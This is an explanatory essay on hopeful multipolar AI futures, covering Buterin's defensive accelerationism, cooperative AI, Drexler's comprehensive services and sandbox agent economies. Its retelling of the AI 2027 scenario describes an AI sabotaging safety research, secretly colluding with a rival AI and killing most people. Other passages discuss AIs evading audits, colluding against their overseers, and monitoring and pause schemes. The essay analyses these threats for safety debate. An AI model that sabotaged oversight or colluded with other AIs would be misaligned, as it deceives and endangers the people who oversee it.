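# Hopeful AI futures with many balanced actors: defensive accelerationism, cooperative AI and decentralization

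## What a future of many balanced AI actors means

In a multipolar future, several AI systems, firms or states hold comparable power and none can dictate to the rest. Some writers expect this future, and some of them also think it is the best one available. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to speed up technologies that protect people and spread power, an approach he calls defensive accelerationism. Researchers in cooperative AI work on systems that can reach agreements and keep them. Others propose spreading the ownership of AI. All of them want a world in which no single laboratory or decision determines the outcome for everyone. This hope does not clearly fit any of the three dominant narratives that *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) identifies, which are warnings of catastrophe, calls for acceleration, and concern about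 harms already under way.

### The plot these futures reject

People who hope for a future of many balanced AI actors reject the scenario in which one laboratory pulls ahead, its AI takes over AI research, and a few people's choice determines what follows. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes that scenario almost month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher and Scott Alexander is a blogger. Their team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises.

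A fictional American company, OpenBrain, starts 3–9 months ahead of its rivals and uses its AI to do AI research. By March 2027 it has a system that outperforms the best human programmers. By September it has Agent-4, whose copies make a year of algorithmic progress every week. DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, has stolen an earlier model and is two months behind. Then OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their work, a whistleblower leaks their memo, and a committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

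*AI 2027* has two endings, which depend on the committee's vote. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to itself, which wins the American government's trust and secretly makes a deal with China's AI. The two countries sign a peace treaty and have a new AI enforce it, but this AI in fact serves the two old ones, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 against continuing. Researchers shut Agent-4 down and train models that reason in readable English. The President closes the AI projects of the five trailing American companies and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's supply rises from 20% to 50%. The resulting superintelligence (an AI far better than any person at every mental task) obeys the committee, makes a deal with its weaker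 Chinese counterpart, and brings peace and great wealth under a world government that the United States clearly controls.

Whether the scenario ends in extinction or a golden age depends on two committee members changing sides. In the good ending, the government also dismantles OpenBrain's domestic competitors, so a reader who fears concentrated power has reason to dislike both endings. Alexander concluded in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that if events move this fast, public campaigns and legislation come too late, and safety depends on people inside the companies.

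*AI 2027* is a hedged forecast. It explains that 2027 was the team's single most likely year for human-level AI at the time of publication, with medians somewhat later, and a note adds that the team hopes none of it happens. Eli Lifland, a member of the team, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a vague story is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people definite hypotheses to dispute. The scenario's detail is useful here because it shows which causal links a more hopeful writer has to break.

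### Three claims the alternatives share

The hopeful alternatives differ a good deal in method. They have three claims in common.

In a future of many balanced AI actors, several actors stay comparable in power. Most of the difficulty is in keeping them comparable. In the AI 2027 scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain also begins with competitors only months behind, and the gap becomes dangerous later, when AI research speeds up. Anyone who hopes for balance therefore needs a reason to think it would last through the period of fastest change.

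Another is that safety comes from standing checks, which work all the time, no matter who is in charge. A city protects itself against fire with building codes, alarms, hydrants and several fire stations, and doesn't depend on one official making the right call on one night. With OpenBrain's committee, by contrast, nearly everything depends on how ten people vote in one month.

The remaining claim is that some AI systems will misbehave and some attacks will get through, but the damage will stay small enough for people to find the cause and fix it. Aviation became safe largely this way, as investigators studied each crash and engineers changed the next aircraft. The method works only if people can detect failures early and survive them. In the race ending, the AI doesn't betray people until it is nearly certain to win, so they see no treachery for years and conclude that the problem has gone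 away.

These claims depend on one another. An auditor can't do much about a company that has become stronger than the state, and repairing a failed system requires someone outside it who has the means to do so.

### Three things "check" can mean

The statement that rivals will "keep one another in check" sounds like one claim, but the word covers three activities.

One actor can check another by resisting its attacks, as a lock keeps a burglar out. For a while in the slowdown ending, OpenBrain and DeepCent have AIs of similar ability and heavily guarded data centers, and neither can do the other much harm by hacking.

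It can also mean detecting and exposing misconduct, as auditors and journalists do. For example, in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the organization behind *AI 2027*, the American government orders the AIs of two rival companies to examine each other for hidden goals.

Balance can also come from competition for users and resources, as when a bad restaurant loses customers to the one across the street. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's trailing rivals try this in July 2027 by releasing their own products, but OpenBrain responds with a cheap model that outclasses them all.

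Evidence that one kind of check works is weak evidence that the others do. The restaurant across the street can take a dishonest owner's customers without doing anything about burglars. An auditor may be able to prove fraud but lack the power to stop it. Competition may also weaken the other two checks, if a company skips security work or testing to ship a product first. Strong competition among AI services is therefore, on its own, poor evidence that anyone could stop an AI-assisted attack.

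### The basic terms

The offense-defense balance compares what an attacker must spend to succeed with what a defender must spend to stop the attack. Graffiti favors the attacker, because a can of paint costs a few dollars and guarding the wall every night costs thousands. A bank vault favors the defender. AI Futures Project calls a field defense-dominant if preventing harm is easier than causing it, and offense-dominant if causing harm is easier. The balance may differ between hacking, biology and psychological manipulation.

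Equal resources don't necessarily make the actors in a multipolar world safe. Suppose two states each have 100 units to spend, and stopping an attack that costs 10 requires a defense that costs 100. Each state can then ruin the other for a tenth of its budget, and a third party with only 10 units could ruin either. Spreading power more evenly would add possible attackers without making anyone harder to attack. If the attack cost 100 and the defense 10, the same spread of power would be fairly safe.

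A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to overpower all the others. A poker player with slightly more chips than the rest of the table doesn't have one, but a player with nearly all the chips does, because they can raise every hand until the others fold. Alexander gives the military example of a nuclear monopoly on Astral Codex Ten, where a country that has the bomb and is willing to use it wins every conflict with a country that doesn't. He points out that even the prospect of such a monopoly is destabilizing. A state that expects its rival to get the weapon next year may give in or gamble on wrecking the rival's program first. The summary of *AI 2027* applies this reasoning to superintelligence and predicts that the race will end in war, a deal or effective surrender.

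Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and its speed determines how much a given lead is worth. Two cars ten seconds apart are a few car lengths apart in a traffic jam and about three hundred meters apart on a highway. In *AI 2027* takeoff lasts from March to December 2027, though Kokotajlo and colleagues think the year's progress could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster. At Agent-4's pace, two months contain more than eight years' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress. (That overstates the total gap somewhat, because the figure covers only better methods, and about half of AI progress has come from more computing power, which grows at its normal speed.)

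Skeptics expect a takeoff over decades, since researchers need scarce chips for their experiments and the economy needs factories and permits. Alexander accepts that experiments are a bottleneck, but argues that faster and smarter AI researchers would still get somewhat more out of the same chips, and that these small gains would compound. He relies partly on a survey in which AI researchers mostly guessed that many AI helpers, with no extra computing power, would speed up their work "somewhat". This is weak evidence for a takeoff of about a year, and much of the disagreement over balanced futures comes from disagreement about whether takeoff would be that fast.

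A misaligned AI is a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. A human comparison is a call-center worker whose bonus depends on how many complaints he closes, and who closes them without solving anything. His managers wanted satisfied customers, but they paid him for closing complaints. Agent-4 goes wrong in a similar way. Its training rewards success at hard tasks but, outside a narrow range of checkable questions, can't distinguish honest answers from ones that only look honest. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare the result to a chief executive who obeys regulations only as far as he must. They also separate ordinary misalignment from the adversarial kind, in which an AI knowingly works against its makers. This distinction matters for any scheme of mutual inspection, because a routine audit will probably catch a worker who games his bonus but may well miss one who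 knowingly works against the company and has access to the audit files.

Differential technological development means influencing the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. A town does this when it builds crossings and streetlights before opening a fast new road. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the idea in 2002. Sandbrink and colleagues (2022) developed it into a principle for governments and funders in the working paper *Differential technology development*, with low-emission technology as their model case. They note that some technologies reduce the risks of others, and some are safer substitutes.

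To follow the principle, people must be able to tell in advance which technologies protect, and then change when technologies arrive. AI makes the first step hard. The training that teaches OpenBrain's first research model to write software also makes it good at hacking, and an engineer could use it to find flaws and repair them, while a thief could use it to find flaws and exploit them.

### Multipolar and optimistic are separate claims

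"Multipolar" describes how power is spread, and "optimistic" adds a claim about how things turn out. A person can accept that the future will be multipolar and deny that it will turn out well.

The 2026 scenario from AI Futures Project changes the starting point of *AI 2027* so that the leading companies are more evenly matched. Two American companies now trail OpenBrain by only one month, while DeepCent trails it by more than six. Humanity survives, but misaligned AIs get three-quarters of space beyond Earth in exchange for peace. The balance among the companies doesn't last, since two of them merge and the government then folds OpenBrain into the merged firm. Its author thinks a close race tempts every company to skimp on safety. He also thinks that having more leading companies raises both the chance that at least one builds a trustworthy AI and the chance that at least one builds a treacherous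 one. He leaves open which effect is stronger.

A future can also go well for most people without a balance of power, as it does in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, where power is about as concentrated as it could be. Some people want many actors but don't trust a balance among them to keep the peace. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) describes a proposal for a verified slowdown between the United States and China, under which companies in several countries would develop AI gradually over perhaps a decade. That plan relies on a treaty and its inspectors to maintain a plurality of actors.

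### Four disputed questions

Whether the hopeful version holds up depends on four questions, and a person can be confident about one and doubtful about the next.

An open question is whether defense can keep up with attack in every field, since a good average across fields is not enough. If defenders can stop hacking but not biological attacks, an attacker will choose biology, and an engineered plague may leave nobody able to repair the damage.

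Whether the leader's advantage stays small depends on how fast AI takes off. Alexander assumed in 2025 that the best open-source AI, which outsiders can run for themselves, lagged the leading companies by a year or two. If takeoff also lasts a year or two, the public's systems will still be near their pre-takeoff level when the leaders' systems pass human level, so they won't be able to act as a check on anyone. In a takeoff of several decades, the same lag would hardly matter.

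Rival AIs might check one another by exposing each other's misconduct, or they might find that they have more to gain by cooperating against the people who run them. In both endings of *AI 2027*, China's AI bargains without its government's knowledge. That is an assumption of the scenario, and experiments on existing systems can at least begin to test it.

Finally, competition could lead people to give up control to AI even while power stays evenly spread among them. A general who waits for human approval may lose to one who lets an AI decide, and a company faces the same pressure from a faster competitor. Each could hand over decisions for sensible reasons, until the balance of power was only between AI systems.

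## Defensive accelerationism: Buterin's program and its reasons

In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto praising technology and markets and attacking anyone who would slow them down. Buterin (2023) responded a month later with *My techno-optimism*, an essay that Fortune (2023) put at 10,000 words. He agrees with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it does serious harm. His main evidence is a century of life expectancy figures, which keep rising despite dips during both world wars. But he disagrees with Andreessen about direction. He argues that the profit motive alone won't lead people to develop the right technologies, and that past problems were solved through deliberate effort. The ozone layer is recovering because governments made a treaty, and solar panels became cheap because decades of worry about the climate led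 governments and companies to pay for research.

His alternative is defensive accelerationism, or d/acc for short. The "d" also stands for decentralization, democracy and differential.

In his follow-up essay *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) explains why the program needs all its parts by describing what would happen without each one. If people spread AI widely but neglect defense, attackers keep the advantage, and the likely result is a catastrophe or a protector who takes over permanently. If they build defenses but leave them to a central authority, that authority may itself be the source of danger. He gives the example of Covid, where government-funded virus research may have started the pandemic and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease was airborne. If they give up acceleration, they lose the benefits of growth, and whoever cheats on the slowdown gets ahead.

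### Why he distrusts a single guardian

Buterin takes seriously the possibility that AI kills everyone. In a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he put the chance of an outcome that bad at 8–9%, down from about 10% a year earlier. Many people with similar worries want one well-governed body to build superintelligence or decide who may build it. He thinks this could be nearly as bad as the danger it is meant to prevent.

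His reason is that AI removes old limits on central power. In the past, rulers could not watch everyone, and their soldiers could refuse to shoot. OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with about 500 employees, and in the 2023 essay Buterin fears that AI would let 500 people, or a board of five, keep a whole country under control. Shortly before the essay, OpenAI's own small board had tried to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, on the basis of secret information, and had refused to explain its decision until employees threatened to leave.

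Buterin told 80,000 Hours that non-libertarians can share this worry, since someone who would accept their own government running the world's AI might feel differently if the government were drawn at random from the major powers. His essay also reports nine small social media polls that asked whether people would rather have one body monopolize advanced AI or see everyone wait ten years for it. A majority chose the delay in all nine. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2023) replied within days in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*. He sympathizes with the conclusion but points out that Buterin's followers tend to be people who want alternatives to state-run money, so the polls are poor evidence about anyone else.

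By the end of 2025 Buterin had widened his list of dangerous concentrations of power. In his essay "Balance of Power", which CoinMarketCap summarizes in *Vitalik Buterin Calls for Decentralization To Prevent Power Concentration*, he warns against big government, big business and what he calls the "big mob".

### Mountains and steppes

Buterin uses geography to link defense and freedom. Switzerland leaves much of its power to its provinces and settles major questions by referendum, and many residents couldn't name the president. Buterin credits part of its survival among stronger neighbors to good political strategy and much of the rest to its mountains. He also cites Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, where, according to the anthropologist James C. Scott, peoples lived outside any state for centuries. The Eurasian steppe is the opposite case because it is flat and open to any army on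 horseback. Islands resemble Switzerland because water makes invasion hard while leaving trade easy.

When attacking is easy, a small community can't protect itself and needs a strong protector, and protectors tend to fight until one of them rules. A community that can easily defend itself can refuse a protector. The Alps made defense easier for the Swiss, and Buterin wants technology to do the same for everyone.

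Buterin also prefers defense because of his experience trying to run institutions without a boss. He advised a scheme in which Ethereum users voted to fund worthy projects, and some of the money went to social media personalities whom others thought harmful. When he proposed letting people pay to take money away from a project, many hated the idea. He concluded that decentralized groups are bad at punishing people and that their attempts usually end in mob justice. Defensive tools reduce the need for punishment. Secure computers give the police less reason to read everyone's messages in search of hackers, and quick vaccines give officials less reason to impose lockdowns.

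The argument is good, but the history supports only part of it. Easy defense makes it possible for free communities to survive, but it doesn't make a community free. Afghanistan's mountains have helped defeat several invaders but haven't led to anything like Swiss government, and Buterin notes that a faraway emperor leaves room for local strongmen to rob and oppress people.

### Four kinds of defense

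Buterin divides defense into physical and digital. Physical defense deals with either large things or microscopic ones. Digital defense deals with either attacks where reasonable people agree on who the attacker is, such as emptying a stranger's account, or attacks where they don't, such as a misleading news story.

For large-scale physical defense, Buterin focuses more on helping people live through supply failures than on missile shields. Most deaths in a nuclear war, he says, would probably come from broken supply chains rather than the blasts. Solar panels with batteries would keep the lights on in a house or clinic after an attack on the grid. He also cites satellite internet, specifically Starlink, which kept Ukraine connected during the war. Starlink only partly fits the program. It frees people from cables that an enemy can cut, but unlike solar panels, it is run by one company that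 can switch it off.

For biological defense, Buterin favors filtering and ventilating indoor air, which works on a virus nobody has identified yet and doesn't depend on people following rules. Suppose each infected person would infect three others, and clean indoor air halves that to 1.5. A further cut of one-third brings it to 1, and below that an outbreak shrinks. In a scenario he sets in 2042, a new virus fades after 60% of people wear masks when a pocket air tester detects it and stay home if they test positive. He also wants open-source vaccines, with published recipes that any modern medical facility could follow, so that a country needn't wait for a foreign company or government to share its supply.

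Cyber defense includes secure chips in phones, which run a small, separate system that stays safe even if an attacker takes over the rest of the device. It also includes zero-knowledge proofs, a kind of cryptography that lets a person prove a statement without revealing anything else. Someone can use the digital signature in their passport to prove that they are a citizen of a country, and that they haven't voted already, without showing which citizen they are. A government still issues the passport, but it no longer has to check each use, and no company needs a database of names. As evidence that such defenses can work, Buterin points to the hundreds of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency that anyone could steal by breaking into the owners' wallets. Most of it has remained secure for over a decade, although he admits that thieves have taken far more than he would like.

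His favorite example of information defense is Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter) that lets users attach corrections to posts. Its algorithm displays a note when people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful, so a large faction can't win by numbers alone and no official decides what is true. His other example is prediction markets, where a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and trades at 60 cents implies a chance of about 60%. Anyone who knows better can make money by trading, which corrects the price. He concedes that only the most prominent questions attract much trading, which makes prices on the others less reliable.

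How well such defenses hold against capable attackers is an empirical question, but the program also needs people to recognize which technologies are defensive. Nielsen thinks this will be very hard. Countries with nuclear weapons have often described them as defensive, and a group can kill people by withholding a vaccine. Buterin accepts that some cases are ambiguous but says that people also argue about what counts as freedom without giving up on it. That reply works for an ideal but is weaker for a funding program, where someone has to decide this year whether to pay for a tool that finds software flaws.

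### His doubts about many superintelligent AIs

The obvious way to spread power is to have many AIs of similar strength, one for each country, company or even person. Buterin calls this "polytheistic AI", and in 2023 he doubted that it would last.

Part of his doubt came from running Ethereum. Thousands of computers keep its records, and if most of them used the same software, one bug or one team could endanger the whole network. Prysm, the leading program, once had a share above 70%, which fell below 45% only because people campaigned to reduce it. Many ordinary markets also drift toward monopoly. He feared that with superintelligent AIs, no one would be strong enough to run such a campaign.

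Buterin told 80,000 Hours that if all AIs grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio of their power never changes. But if they grow faster than exponentially, because better AIs are also better at improving themselves, a small lead widens. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two AIs start with abilities of 1 and 1.1, and each improves at a rate equal to the square of its ability (dx/dt = x²). When the weaker AI reaches 2, the stronger is at about 2.4, and when the weaker reaches 10, the stronger is at 110. The stronger AI's lead in time is still the same, since the weaker follows the same path after a fixed delay. Buterin's worst case is a single sudden discovery, such as a way to get a hundred times more computing power, which its finder uses to make all the other discoveries first.

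Nielsen agrees. He is "very skeptical" of arguments for multiple poles because information businesses so often end with one winner. So at least in 2023, Buterin, the best-known advocate of spreading power, did not expect rivalry among AIs to keep power spread out. His case for d/acc depends on strong defenses and on humans not falling far behind.

Buterin thought that even if AIs reached a stable balance among themselves, humans would be their pets. A person giving orders to a superintelligence would be like an eight-year-old who legally owned an adult, and the adult would soon talk the child into signing away that ownership. Nielsen thinks this argument needs more work. People still run the chess world, even though chess is very competitive and programs have long been far better at it than people.

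Buterin proposes that humans merge with AI. The first step is tools that keep a person involved throughout, such as an image editor in which artist and AI take turns. Brain-computer interfaces would later cut the delay between a person and a machine from seconds to milliseconds, and eventually people might upload their minds. Wiblin objected that the interfaces will probably arrive after dangerous AI does, and that even if they come in time, the human part may only slow the machine down, as a bird would slow a plane built around it. Buterin answered that today's AI is already built around humans, because it is trained on their writing, and that success depends on social skills that humans evolved to have. He also admitted that competition might eliminate the human part in the long run.

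That last concession seems to me to meaningfully weaken the plan, because competition was the reason for merging. Nielsen adds that technology tends to give control to toolmakers, even when the tools are open source. For example, he is free to rewrite his web browser, but in practice he uses the one he gets.

Buterin returned to this theme in 2026. In February, he publicly rebuked a developer who had built a highly independent AI agent, objecting to "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AIs (ForkLog, *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*). In May, he discussed the dangers of relying too much on automated systems in an interview published by Andreessen's firm, a16z (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026, *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*). He also discussed "sanctuary technology", his newer term for systems that offer safety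 and coordination without taking away people's freedom to act.

### Two policies in case time is short

Buterin found the criticism from people who work on AI safety most compelling. They said that filtered air and secure software would be excellent if the world had fifty years, but that AI might match humans in three years and far surpass them in another three. In January 2025 Buterin therefore asked what regulation he would support if danger were high and perhaps five years away.

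Buterin wanted rules that wouldn't go out of date. California's bill SB-1047 covered models that cost over $100 million to train, but the Chinese company DeepSeek later trained a leading model for about $6 million. He also expected governments to exempt their own militaries, which he considers the most likely source of an AI disaster.

His milder policy is legal liability, under which people harmed by an AI can sue. If a firm's AI agent broke into a water company's computers and poisoned the supply, Buterin would start with the firm, because the user decides what the AI does. Users who faced liability would also demand products that stay under control. If the firm couldn't pay for the damage, the court could turn to the service that hosts the AI or the company that developed it. He also suggests making the water company liable for having equipment that an AI could take over. This would serve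 d/acc by giving every owner of important machinery a reason to secure it, though it may seem harsh on a victim. Liability is limited in the worst cases, since no company can pay for damage larger than its assets and no one would be left to sue after an extinction. Buterin acknowledges that it doesn't restrain militaries.

If liability weren't enough, Buterin would want the ability to impose a "soft pause", cutting the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Manufacturers would put a special chip into industrial AI hardware, but not into consumer laptops. The hardware would stop unless it received new digital signatures every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every device, so the signers couldn't shut down one country and leave another running, or quietly exempt an army.

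Buterin prefers this to the plan of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wants the United States to win a decisive advantage and then make China accept limits. Buterin thinks that if someone has to impose limits, those limits should bind everyone equally.

### Whether the pause restores the decisive moment

The soft pause relies on a few officials to make a decisive choice at a critical moment, which a hopeful future of balanced actors was supposed to avoid. Someone must notice that an AI has become dangerous, and at least one of three bodies must then stop signing. Buterin had acknowledged to 80,000 Hours a year earlier that nobody knows whether there will be a clear alarm before it is too late.

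The decision would still differ from the committee vote in *AI 2027*, where six of ten members had to agree before the company stopped using its AI. Under Buterin's rule, all three bodies must agree to continue, so one doubtful body is enough to force a pause. The signers could also reverse a mistaken pause the following week, though the interruption would be very expensive.

But that cost would make the signers hesitate, and it grows as more of the economy runs on AI. The same design lets each body threaten to shut down the world's data centers to get what it wants. Weekly signatures could also be too slow, because an AI as fast as Agent-4 in *AI 2027* could do a lot between the last signature and the shutdown.

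The harder problem is using the time well. Buterin calls both policies "temporary stopgaps", because whatever a supercomputer can do today, a laptop will probably do about five years later. The pause is worth having only if defenders use it to secure software, clean the air and prepare vaccines. He thinks a year of wartime effort can equal a hundred years of complacency, and the speed of the Covid vaccines gives this some support, but replacing the ventilation in a continent's schools would take longer. The shutdown is also all-or-nothing, so it would take away most of the AI defenders would want to use. It would make more sense to spend the years before the pause on defenses and treat the pause as insurance.

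So the program does bring back a decisive moment, but in a milder form, because more people can say no and the choice might be reversed. Buterin's later remarks make it less clear who would build the system. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety* reports that in March 2026 he criticized the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he had once given a fortune, for turning to political campaigns. He said that big, well-funded campaigns easily produce results that are "both authoritarian and fragile". It's hard to see how chips controlled by three international bodies would reach the world's data centers without a campaign of that size.

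He has also turned against a strategy he calls Plan C, in which safety-minded laboratories try to get ahead of less trusted ones and then push for a worldwide halt. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (December 2026), he thinks such a race would create mistrust even among careful laboratories. He called instead for wider defensive capacity, more access to open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), and splitting model weights, presumably so that no single holder has the whole model.

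### Who pays for defense

Defense is often a public good, meaning that people benefit whether or not they pay. A railway station that filters its air protects its passengers and everyone they would have met that evening, but only the station pays. Nielsen thinks the central gap in the 2023 essay is that Buterin says profit won't steer technology toward safety but doesn't say how to change what is profitable. Nielsen's example is the Covid vaccines, whose makers captured almost none of the value they created. He thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times as much.

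Decentralization makes the problem worse, as Buterin acknowledged in 2025. A company usually earns money by controlling something, and d/acc's supporters want projects that nobody controls. Buterin had already helped develop quadratic funding, which adds money from a common pool to small donations and rewards the number of donors more than the size of their gifts. In the basic formula, a project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If a hundred people gave $1 each, the project would receive $10,000, while a single gift of $100 would bring it only $100. In practice the organizers scale the results down to fit the pool. But quadratic funding became a popularity contest, in which apps that people see every day did well and the obscure code underneath them got nothing.

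His newer scheme, deep funding, is an ingenious way to divide money among projects, but someone still has to provide the money. Jurors only have to say which of two projects contributed more to a third, and by how much, because people are bad at judging absolute value. In a well-known study, people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000 or 200,000. Competing AI models estimate the comparisons that jurors didn't make, and the system gives most weight to the models that best match the jurors' answers.

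Much of the funding so far has come from luck. In 2021 the creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, sent Buterin half of their coins for publicity, and the price soared. He gave a large part to CryptoRelief, a medical effort in India. The windfall also led to Balvi, which funds vaccines, early detection of epidemics and other work against airborne disease on condition that the results are open source. CryptoPotato reports that the Future of Life Institute got about $500 million from its share. More recently, Buterin has committed about $40 million to secure hardware and systems.

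Ordinary investment can work where a defense has paying customers. After reading Buterin's essay, the startup incubator Entrepreneur First launched a program named def/acc. As 80,000 Hours described it, founders get living expenses for 12 weeks while they look for partners and ideas, the incubator gets an option to invest $250,000, and the founders spend another 12 weeks preparing the company to raise money. This model suits a company that sells security software better than one that gives away a vaccine recipe.

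In November 2024 Devcon, the Ethereum developers' conference, held a day of d/acc talks on subjects from biodefense to brain technology. It closed with a panel of Buterin and two economists from outside the Ethereum world, Hanson and Dourado (*d/acc closing panel*, 2024). Buterin was pleased that people from distant fields took an interest in each other's work. In March 2026 the Ethereum Foundation issued a 38-page mandate that, according to Blockchain Commons, made his idea of sanctuary technologies official. These events show that the program has money and followers, but when Buterin surveyed its fields in 2025, the leading projects in most of them, including vaccines and brain-computer interfaces, were still proprietary.

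### Recipes for ruin

A day after publishing his notes, Nielsen added what he called his one major concern. He writes that humanity has usually handled dangerous technologies through feedback. For example, damage to the ozone layer led to a treaty, and worry about the climate led to carbon taxes and cheaper solar power. He sees d/acc as a way to strengthen that feedback, and he approves of it.

But there may be what Nielsen calls recipes for ruin, technologies that could destroy civilization and are trivial to make once someone knows how. If no such recipe exists, he finds d/acc very sensible. If one does, the world is vulnerable in Nick Bostrom's sense: some attainable technology makes destruction likely unless governance changes greatly. Better locks and cleaner air wouldn't be enough to prevent that. Nielsen thinks the only sensible way to govern such a recipe would be to avoid discovering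 it, and a program of acceleration offers little help with that.

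## Cooperative AI: agents that bargain, commit and hold one another to account

Defenses can protect actors of similar power from one another, but these actors also need ways to make deals and keep them. Researchers in cooperative AI study how AI could help, both as a tool for people and as agents, which are AI systems that act on someone's behalf, for instance by booking a flight or negotiating a price. The hope is that millions of such agents would find bargains that people now miss, and that those bargains would hold together a world without a single ruler.

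### Four capacities

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed the field's name and an agenda for it. It defines the goal as helping individuals, human or machine, to improve their joint welfare. An AI can do exactly what its owner wants and still fail at this. For example, two self-driving cars may block each other at a junction because each is obeying an owner who is late.

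They single out four capacities: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. A self-driving car needs them all. It has to understand whether a pedestrian staring at a phone has noticed it, and communicate, for instance by warning the cars behind it about debris. Commitment matters when a driver waiting for a parking space blocks the lane. He would let the drivers behind him pass if they could commit to leaving him the space, but they can't, so everyone waits. Institutions are the rules and bodies that shape everyone's behavior, such as a congestion charge.

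Governments have the same problems on a larger scale. Dafoe and colleagues point out that every country would gain from pooled vaccine research and early warnings of disease. But a government that has promised to share medical supplies faces great pressure to keep them once its own citizens fall ill, and better communication doesn't remove that pressure. Commitment is probably the hardest of the four in a multipolar world, because no higher authority can make the strongest actors keep their promises.

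A person can't prove what he intends, but an AI agent could in principle let another agent inspect its code or run a copy of it to see how it behaves. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists this kind of mutual transparency as a research direction. It is hard to do at present because a modern AI's behavior comes from billions of numbers that nobody can read as a programmer reads code, and because an owner could swap the agent for a different one after the inspection.

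### Many services instead of one mind

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler doubts that superintelligence has to be a single agent. He argues that customers pay for finished tasks, such as a translated page or a designed part, and that no single task needs every ability. Companies can therefore meet demand with many separate systems, each with a bounded job, including some that develop new systems. Together these "comprehensive AI services", as he calls them, could do whatever a superintelligence could, without any of them having its own plans for the world.

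People could then set AI systems to check one another. To design a bridge, they might ask several systems for proposals and several others to look for faults. Drexler expects engineers to work this way anyway, because it produces better bridges. A deceptive system would have to get its lie past every critic. If ten critics each have an even chance of exposing the lie and act independently, all ten will fail to expose it about once in a thousand times, whereas ten copies of one model may all fail half the time. Diversity matters more than numbers, so Drexler would give the systems different knowledge and opposing roles. He would also use frozen copies that carry no memory from one task to the next, so that they have little chance to collude.

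Drexler admits that services could help someone build a dangerous agent, and that a set of linked services might begin to behave like an agent even if nobody designed it to. His forecast that military and commercial competition would create little demand for open-ended, self-directed agents has held up less well. Hammond and colleagues expect agents that act and adapt on their own to have an advantage over systems that keep a human in the loop, and companies now sell increasingly independent agents for many kinds of work.

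Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that general, human-level ability may first appear in a group of agents with complementary skills, though no single agent has it. They call this the patchwork AGI (artificial general intelligence) hypothesis. A laboratory that tested each agent separately would miss this ability.

Their remedy is to have agents trade inside "sandbox economies", digital markets separated from the human economy by a barrier and backed by audits, reputations and oversight. Tomašev and others had described such markets three months earlier in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), which calls the amount that gets through the barrier "permeability". Suppose the agents trade in credits, and a bank converts credits into dollars once a day after a check. If the agents crashed the market in one second, the damage would then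 be confined to the credits. The safeguards have to be in place beforehand, since agents can make thousands of decisions before a person reads the first one. But a fully sealed sandbox would be useless to anyone outside, because the agents' work reaches people through the same openings as their mistakes. A firm in a hurry has a reason to widen those openings.

### Bargaining over everything

*Gaming the Future* (Duettmann, 2024) puts bargaining at the center. It updates a 2022 book that Duettmann wrote with Mark S. Miller and Christine Peterson. It starts from the premise that people want different futures, and artificial minds may want even stranger things, so nobody can be trusted to choose for everyone. People usually accept a deal only if they expect to gain from it, so a long series of voluntary deals should tend to make some people better off without making others worse off.

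Larger deals need contracts, which bind people to future actions. Duettmann hopes that smart contracts will make them available to everyone. A smart contract is a program that can hold both sides' deposits and pay out when a condition is met, so two strangers could use one without sharing a court. It can only act on conditions it can check, such as whether a payment arrived, and not on whether a roofer did good work. The software also has to be secure, and Duettmann, like Buterin, treats cryptocurrency as a test of that. She prefers to have many parties monitor each other for dangerous technologies than to have a single state monitor them all.

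Voluntary deals can hurt people who aren't part of them. Séb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind, thinks AI agents could largely solve this problem. His essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), written in a personal capacity, builds on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that if bargaining were cheap, a polluter and a neighbor could settle their dispute themselves. Say a factory earns $100 a day from a process whose smoke does $60 of harm to a neighbor with a right to clean air. Any payment between $60 and $100 leaves both better off. If the smoke did $150 of harm, the factory would stop. But with 10,000 neighbors, finding and negotiating with them all would cost more than the deal is worth, so governments impose a rule instead.

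Krier imagines that everyone has a personal agent that knows their preferences and can negotiate at almost no cost. A delivery truck's agent sees a price for entering a street where a child has asthma. If a detour costs $4, the agent pays when the residents ask for $3 in total and reroutes the truck when they ask for $6. A neighbor in labor gets a clear road for free. When a factory wants to pollute more, the agents of 10,000 residents could instantly form a coalition and negotiate a single price.

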